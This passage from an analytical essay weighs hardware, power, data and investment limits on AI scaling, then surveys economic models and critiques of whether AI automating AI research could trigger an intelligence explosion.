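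He thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. Some of its layers process information locally, and others, called attention, fetch relevant information from further away. A new design might fetch information somewhat better, but he expects the gains to be small.

His next premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". In a mature field, most new ideas refine old ones, so each adds little, and each further improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the last. He cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions have ruled out many theories without explaining dark matter.

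For years this rule hardly hurt AI, because the GPUs that train most models were improving exponentially too. Developers who needed ten times the compute could wait for better chips and pay much the same. Dettmers argues that this has ended. GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018", he writes, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once. These included circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, faster memory placed beside the processor, and storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 16 halves the data a chip has to move. Engineers then went to eight bits and to four, but four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so little room remains. Dettmers expected improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". After that, each step in capability would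 need exponentially growing budgets.

Dettmers's comparison with the brain is less convincing. He argues that human brains can't get bigger because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed two larger brains, and that digital computers are approaching a similar limit. But a brain has to get its 20 watts from a single body, while the owner of a data centre can add more power. The largest AI data centre has about 1,037 megawatts, enough for some 50 million brains. Dettmers also uses a stricter definition of AGI than *From AGI to ASI* does. His requires the ability to do physical work, so part of the prediction in his title is about robots.

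### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and works for the AI cloud company Together AI, replied within about a week. He argued that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and models answering users often achieve less than 10%. Fu thought training with four-bit numbers could bring further gains. He also called models a lagging indicator, because those available in December 2025 were trained on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs came into use.

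This headroom is limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, and no real program reaches 100%. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the future of scaling, estimates that the raw compute of the largest training systems grows about 3.55 times a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth. Running models offers more room for improvement, since raising utilization from 5% could multiply useful compute by up to 20.

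The problem Dettmers describes also causes some of the low utilisation, because circuits stand idle while they wait for data. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can come to take up most of the running time. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much of this waiting better software can remove.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, takes a view close to Fu's. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, he argues that engineers who design the model, its software and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take nearly seven doublings. This approach may also tie a model to one kind of chip. DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and the model runs poorly on Google's chips.

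Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed on a good deal. Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control a chip's calculations. His argument relies on better kernels, so current models may help recover some of the wasted capacity. Dettmers was just as enthusiastic about agents, and wrote the same month that they should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

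### What happened by late 2026

Nvidia's chips have become faster since 2018, although the latest gains fit Dettmers's account better than the earlier ones did. *Slowdown After 2028* compares three generations at the same 16-bit precision, so the gains don't come from using shorter numbers. The A100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, does 0.3 quadrillion operations a second. The H100 does one quadrillion and a Blackwell package does 2.5 quadrillion, an eightfold gain over the A100. But a Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, each only about a quarter faster than an H100.

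The same essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, that compute per dollar improves by 1.39 times a year after inflation. If that rate held from 2018, a dollar bought ten times as much compute in 2025. Dettmers can reply that one-off features account for much of the gain, which would defend his prediction about future chips but not his claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018.

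Most of the growth in training systems has come from buying more chips. The Blackwell system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have about 150 times the raw compute of GPT-4's cluster. Its chips would be about eight times as fast, and there would be about 18 times as many of them, more than 400,000 compared with 24,000. Much as Dettmers said, developers now pay more for scale than they did when it came from better chips.

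So far they have kept paying. Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. When Dettmers published his post, the record was about 370,000. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had estimated 1.4 million for 2026. In November, Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity of any site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

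Colossus 2 has dropped to second by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the first two is uncertain. An owner also does not necessarily devote a whole site to one training run.

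The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power about every ten. Capacity has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so compute per watt has risen roughly 40% a year. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips no longer improve. However, capacity is measured in H100 equivalents, which count peak arithmetic, and Dettmers argues that memory can't keep up with that peak.

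Current plans suggest slower growth. Epoch AI projects that the leading site at the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents. That would be 3.4 times the July 2026 figure, whereas the past trend would give about six times over the same 18 months. But owners can build a site from empty land in under two years, and Epoch AI's projection excludes sites where construction has not begun, so a new project could still take the lead.

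Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in what models can do, but the results of 2026 don't look like a plateau. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, moved Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into a different programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It is less clear how much of this came from larger clusters. Over the past year, training after pretraining, often on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, has begun to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute. Dettmers allows for such changes, but he thinks the gains from moving to a new kind of problem also run out.

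His limit of one or two years runs to December 2027, so it has not expired. Clusters kept growing in the first year, and the contracts for the second are largely in place.

### What ten years of growth would give

Better chips are only one reason AI becomes cheaper. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They estimate that over the past decade, hardware delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, investment grew about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms had the same effect as tripling compute each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10.

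| What continues to grow | Yearly factor | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25, rounded to 10 | 10 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5, rounded to 4 | about 1 million |
| Algorithms only | 3 | about 59,000 |

Without rounding, hardware and algorithms together would give a 3.4-million-fold improvement over ten years, rather than one-million-fold. Using the rounded figure, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. If chips stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, better algorithms alone would still cut the cost to about $17,000 in ten years.

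If Dettmers is right about chips, the algorithmic factor therefore matters most, but it is uncertain. The estimate of a threefold gain per year comes partly from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute a newer program needed to match the best result of 2012. Another estimate, for modern models, is sixfold per year, which would compound over ten years to a gain of 60 million, about a thousand times the 59,000 that a threefold rate gives. Dettmers, who argues that refinements of existing ideas yield little, would expect the rate to fall. Genewein and colleagues agree that most of the progress came from many small changes rather than breakthroughs like the transformer, but those changes still produced a threefold gain each year. Researchers also test new algorithms on ever larger computers, so progress might slow if hardware and budgets both stopped growing.

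Prices have fallen faster than these estimates imply. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten a year in one study that Genewein and colleagues cite, and by a factor of 13 a year in another. Part of the drop comes from competition between sellers and more efficient ways of serving users. Three years of data is also a short record for a ten-year forecast.

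Effective compute measures how efficiently a developer can reach a given level of performance. It doesn't measure capability itself or show how much more a larger budget would achieve. Genewein and colleagues note that even chess programs needed better ways of choosing which moves to examine, as well as more compute.

If Dettmers's rule holds, each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before. Growth in effective compute by a factor of ten billion over ten years would then allow ten steps, a factor of one million would allow six, and a factor of 59,000 nearly five. Even if investment growth and hardware gains both ended, the number of steps would fall only by half. Nobody knows how many steps separate present models from superintelligence, or whether such steps lead there at all.

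Cheaper compute would matter even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues predict what they call cognitive industrialisation, in which the mental work that AI can do today becomes a cheap commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. The savings would be smaller where users always need the strongest model. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders would both spend their savings on running more AI.

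### The shortage of training data

Developers also need text to train models on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text later this decade. People produce useful new text more slowly than models grow. Images, sound and video add to the training data, though perhaps not by enough.

One remedy is for models to write their own training material, but when researchers trained models repeatedly on their own output, performance levelled off or got worse. The method works better if developers first use extra compute to improve the output, for example by having a model make many attempts and keeping only the best. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way, learning from games it played against itself. Most human work, however, has no test of success as simple as winning a game.

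Dettmers and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI have shown that the test can be surprisingly loose. They wanted to train a coding model with 32 billion weights but could not afford to check thousands of examples. Instead, they picked random functions in working programs and told a larger model that there was a bug nearby. Usually there was none, so the larger model found something else to improve, such as a missing check or poor documentation. They had it describe the supposed problem and solve it again from the description, and accepted the example if enough lines in the two solutions matched.

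A program with 1,000 functions could yield 51,000 examples, because the team could ask for 51 types of bug in each function. The small model matched its teacher on the program in question and did better with enough data. This is good evidence that synthetic data can replace scarce human data in a narrow field where a better teacher exists. It doesn't show that the strongest models can teach themselves to improve much further in every field.

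The data shortage is harder to solve for robots. Dettmers expects their learning to follow scaling laws like those of language models, but data from the physical world are much more expensive to collect. The main remedy is simulation. Genewein and colleagues note that where a good simulator exists, developers can generate more data by using more compute. They would then need more chips and electricity to overcome the shortage.

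### Power and chips

Until recently, data-centre builders in the United States could often use electrical equipment that closed factories left behind. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the example of Google's first data centre, which the company built beside a former aluminium plant. Such sites can't meet the demand from the present boom. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest proposals are for several gigawatts each, and their developers plan to build their own power supply, separate from the public grid.

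Building a private power supply avoids the wait for a grid connection but can bring other delays. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that one site for Oracle had slipped to 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline. But the firm rejected headlines that half of the American data centres due in 2026 were late. The headlines relied on a Sightline Climate estimate that builders had started work on only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due that year. SemiAnalysis called the calculation flawed and said its baseline was wrong by multiples.

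By October SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction and forecast that the industry would add 50 in 2027 alone. In July Epoch AI had put the electricity use of all the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts. The forecast is bold, and SemiAnalysis sells such data to clients. In August the firm had argued that SpaceX alone could reach 10 gigawatts or more by the end of 2027. It regards 2027 as largely settled and 2028 as less secure, mainly because Texas has frozen permits and opposition to data centres has spread to both political parties. Some companies propose to put data centres in orbit, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the rockets could damage the ozone layer and the hardware could increase the risk of collisions in space.

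If builders find enough electricity, chips may run short next. Patel expects the final limit to be the supply of the Dutch company ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), he thinks this could hold new AI capacity to about 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. That is four times his firm's forecast for 2027, so this limit would still allow several years of growth. Memory is already in short supply, and AI's demand for it has raised the price of phones and personal computers.

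More factories would ease the shortage. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that they cost little compared with what customers pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise whole new generations of them. But even with enough money, they take time to build. Buyers can also turn to other designs. SemiAnalysis reported in October that Amazon's Trainium chip had become good enough for training models as well as running them. DeepSeek now supports Huawei's Ascend chips. In China, chips seem to be scarcer than power. SemiAnalysis visited a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia where builders had finished 120 of a planned 800 megawatts within a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the same region, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

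### The cost of the build-out

The largest cloud companies will spend about $716 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from roughly $437 billion in 2025, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*. About two thirds goes to chips and other equipment, compared with half historically. Many Wall Street estimates for 2027 are above $850 billion.

These sums are growing more slowly than the effective-compute calculation assumes. Total spending rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 2026. Even if the whole shift towards equipment happened that year, spending on equipment rose by a factor of about 2.2. A total of $850 billion in 2027 would be a further increase by a factor of 1.2. Replacing the assumed factor of 2.5 with 1.2 cuts the yearly growth in effective compute from a factor of about 11 to 5.4.

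The companies have so far paid for most of the construction out of their own income. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Lenders presumably expect AI to earn the money back, and SemiAnalysis thinks each megawatt used to run models could bring in $100 million a year in revenue. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would bring in $100 billion a year.

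Dettmers thinks the investment could lose its value quickly. If clever software or small, specialised models can match the largest ones, a huge cluster becomes a liability for the company that owns it. His own project gives this view some support, since repeating its baseline result costs about $500. But his small model learned from the output of a much larger one, which also cost money to train.

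Even if every data centre earns a profit, investment can't grow by a factor of 2.5 a year for long. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. After four more years at that pace, it would exceed half of today's GDP. Unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, that factor will shrink towards one within a few years. Over a decade, growth in effective compute of four or five times a year is a more realistic assumption than ten, if algorithms keep improving as they have.

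## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Human researchers have so far produced most of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Good's argument implies that the pace would rise once machines did the research. Economists have turned the argument into equations, mostly adapted from models of how new ideas drive economic growth. In these equations, machines that design better machines don't always cause an intelligence explosion, because progress may speed up or slow down depending on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

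### The growth equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed amount of compute. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that, applied to software, gives

growth rate of S = δ · R^λ · S^(−β)

where R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

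With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. AI laboratories have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that when AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), so the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger.

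Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so λ − β is 0.25. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, and the next doubling takes 0.84 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time 1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + … approaches 6.3 years. S would become infinite by then, which is a singularity in the strict sense. If β is instead 1, λ − β is −0.25. Each doubling then takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and S never becomes infinite.

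| | λ − β = 0.25 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 11 weeks | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 6.1 years | 20 years | 164 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. Even the slowing case brings a thousandfold gain in 25 years with no additional chips. But the last column is a counterexample to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to his claim.

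The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers that are no more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. He says nobody in this line of research has yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of the return to research

Progress accelerates when λ/β is above one. This ratio, the return to research, is easier to estimate than either exponent. During steady growth, the gain from extra effort (λ times the growth rate of R) must offset the loss from ideas becoming harder to find (β times the growth rate of S). The return is therefore the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. If software quality and research effort both triple each year, the return is one.

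Tom Davidson has done much of the modelling. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth for Forethought, concludes that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. By that estimate, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, using the same computers.

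Other estimates are less clear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of them. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. A later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden uses computer vision data and gives a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers estimate 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Most of these ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

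A return that starts above one also doesn't guarantee a large jump, because it may fall as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks the simple equation is wrong because it allows a larger number of researchers to make up for a lack of skill. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

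His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Progress in AI can raise *capability*, the share of these tasks that AI can do, or *efficiency*, the output from each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An explosion requires a return above one on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks, and the workforce of AI researchers doesn't grow.

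Tadepalli estimates capability growth from *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, because the rest came from extra compute, which his scenario rules out. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

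The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above one, which produces an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and he warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. The estimates behind this input differ widely. One, based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, is about 9% a year.

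The high return on capability is also somewhat doubtful. It depends on the assumption that length alone decides whether AI can do a research task, so a long, routine job counts as harder than a short one that needs a rare insight. The model also gives no special role to AI with better research judgement than any human, which would make an explosion more likely, and leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which would make one less likely.

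### Experiments need compute

An AI researcher with a new idea for training has to test it, and the test may occupy thousands of chips. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the chips stay the same, most of the new researchers may have to wait for a turn. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and compute, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If it is above one, the two are substitutes, so careful thought can replace many experiments and progress can continue with more thought alone. If it is below one, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops helping, just as extra drivers stop helping once every taxi has one.

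In the standard formula, if labour and compute are complements, adding researchers without adding compute has a limited benefit. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the two inputs matter equally at the start, even infinitely many researchers would only double the effective research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection, that an acceleration driven by software would last only until compute became the bottleneck. Epoch AI had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy.

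Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply the estimate. In their model, if labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in the simple equation. If they are complements, it requires β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

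The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as would be expected if compute can easily replace labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

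Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the best current models. Researchers may need experiments that large because a discovery made on a small model may not hold for a large one. As the best models grow, each such experiment takes more compute, so a laboratory with ten times the compute may be able to run no more of them than before. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If the true value is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

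Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI's research compute in one year, a third of what it spent on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they priced compute in another way.

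At an intermediate elasticity of exactly one, limited compute slows the loop but does not cap it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explored this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to a summary of their post, compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. If compute stops growing, AI labour can increase only the remaining third, and the effective return drops about threefold, to below one.

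People who expect an explosion have a good reply to the strictest form of the objection. Under the formula for complements, if unlimited researchers could only double the output of today's chips, then unlimited chips could only double the output of today's researchers. Applied to a laboratory whose staff had only an abacus, the formula would set a similarly low limit on their gains from modern computers, which is absurd. The elasticity therefore can't stay that low over the whole range. It could still be low over the next few steps, and Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that it might fall over time, so that an explosion begins and then fades. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* drops the constant-elasticity formula, but the most important unknown in its replacement can't yet be measured and has no historical parallel.

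Eth and Davidson accept that limited experiments would slow progress but think researchers could find ways around the limit, such as learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu agree that compute is much less of a bottleneck if small experiments reliably predict the behaviour of large models. They would like laboratories to run controlled trials, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more compute or more staff.

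### Whether the feedback sustains itself now

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three effects gives the strength of the loop, and if the product is above one, the acceleration sustains itself.

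Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on it when effective compute rises by a factor of 2.7. They take the return to research as one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. How much one extra point adds to research productivity is unknown. The product of these three numbers exceeds one if a point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to it made the company's research about 15% more productive.

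Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the loop's strength from the last two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate their gain, so the true strength is probably lower.

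This is the best evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but it rests on rough numbers. The calculation assumes a return to research of one. With 1.89, the estimate Tadepalli lists for language models, the result is 1.06, just above the threshold. The 9% is also an average over a period in which models became more useful for research, so the latest value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to keep strengthening and do not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

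Progress driven by AI improving AI could also accelerate for a while and then slow. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that one's cost to nothing would at most double overall efficiency. Low-level chip programs have a similar limit. If they already run at 50% of the best possible speed, they can become at most twice as fast. A laboratory might therefore see several months of accelerating progress, a "growth spurt", until AI used up the gains it was able to find.

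More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for the chips, data and experiments used to improve it further. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues modelled such feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) and showed mathematically that several loops together can produce an acceleration when none is strong enough alone. This revenue could therefore relieve a shortage of compute, but only as fast as suppliers could build factories and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower.

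### The time each generation takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can begin work. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time* and shows that accounting for it changes the mathematics.

If every generation takes at least a fixed time, say three months, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each makes a finite improvement, so S can't become infinite in that period, however large the improvements are. A singularity is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as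 the last.

Growth may be faster than any exponential even if generation time can't shrink to zero. If each generation squares the ability of the one before, a starting value of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four steps. Ord thinks this kind of growth, very fast but never infinite, is a more likely result of self-improvement than a singularity. He describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI replaces people in the improvement process, settles at a faster exponential rate when generation times reach their minimum, and levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

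An intelligence explosion could still be harmful without a strict singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year. A superintelligence does not have to be infinitely capable, so ruling out a strict singularity does not rule out AI reaching the standard in *From AGI to ASI*.

Another limit is the time that experiments take. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who chooses which hypothesis to test next. A perfect researcher always picks a productive one. An ordinary researcher recognises a productive one 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the ordinary researcher succeeds in 19% of tests, and the perfect researcher works about five times as fast. The advantage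 never exceeds tenfold, however rare productive hypotheses are, because the ordinary researcher still picks one at least 10% of the time and each test takes both researchers equally long.

The tenfold limit follows from the assumption that the ordinary researcher recognises good hypotheses 10% of the time. If the figure were 0.1%, the limit would be a thousandfold. But Luuk's simulations do illustrate Kelly's point that a cleverer scientist can't shorten a necessary experiment. Even the perfect researcher took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. AI research mostly takes place on computers, where small tests can be quick, but a full training run still takes months. Eth and Davidson name that delay as the other main obstacle to an explosion.

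### What measurements can settle

Ord shows that growth need not explode when the strength of the loop passes one. Whether it runs to infinity depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, not only on the part that researchers have observed. Returns that are above one now might later fall below it, or the reverse. A measurement of 1.2 is evidence for an explosion and a measurement of 0.8 is evidence against, but neither is conclusive. Most published estimates lie near one, where a small error can change which outcome they support.

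Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI seems to be improving exponentially may depend mostly on the scale used.

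A measure can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose engineers measure how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. When it stops making mistakes, the figure becomes infinite, although the system has only reached 100% on those tasks. Ord warns that METR's time horizons behave in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do every task of the kind METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. This warning applies directly to Tadepalli's high return on capability, because he calculates it from those horizons.

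### Thorstad's objections

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the most systematic critique of Good's argument. He challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim's supporters have not justified their assumptions about growth, and gives five reasons for doubt.

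He first argues that the hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence because it predicts growth unlike almost anything in history, and that Good offered only a short verbal argument. This criticism of Good is fair. Later researchers have specified what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold and have begun to measure it, but an estimated return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, is not strong evidence.

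Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. However, the growth equation already includes this effect as β, and the chip industry is a poor example for Thorstad's argument. The 18-fold increase amounts to about four doublings of research effort over roughly four decades, during which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, a return far above one. If chips could have done the research on chips, and nothing else had been scarce, progress would have accelerated. Bloom and colleagues found much lower returns in other fields, and software could resemble those.

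Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine tenths of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only ten times as fast. The evidence on experimental compute supports this objection. How strong it is depends on how long AI remains unable to speed up the last tenth, and in Tadepalli's model the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking. But even a ten-year bottleneck would be enough to show that the claim Thorstad is attacking is wrong to say "quickly".

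Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical resources run out, and growth that looks exponential or faster usually bends into an S-curve. Modellers of intelligence explosions, including Ord, mostly agree, but they disagree with him about how high the ceiling is. A ceiling slightly above the human level would support his argument, but one a million times higher would take effect too late to do so. The growth models do not show how high the ceiling is.

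Finally, Thorstad argues, much as Dettmers does, that linear gains in performance take exponentially growing resources, with chess and weather forecasting among his examples. The Elo example weakens this argument, since linear progress on one scale can be exponential on another. The argument still has some force because some scales matter more than others. For self-improvement, the relevant question is how much a gain in ability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this directly, though roughly, at no more than 9% per point, which currently favours Thorstad.

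Thorstad finds the main philosophical defences no stronger. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that a pattern among humans, even if real, is weak evidence about whether it would continue far beyond them. Ord found much the same difficulty with measurements over a limited range.

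Thorstad's case is strong against the view that an explosion is certain or nearly certain, but weaker as a reason to think one will not happen. This is because three of his five reasons (ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks and diminishing gains) correspond to quantities in the models, and current estimates of those quantities fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

### Deciding what counts as better

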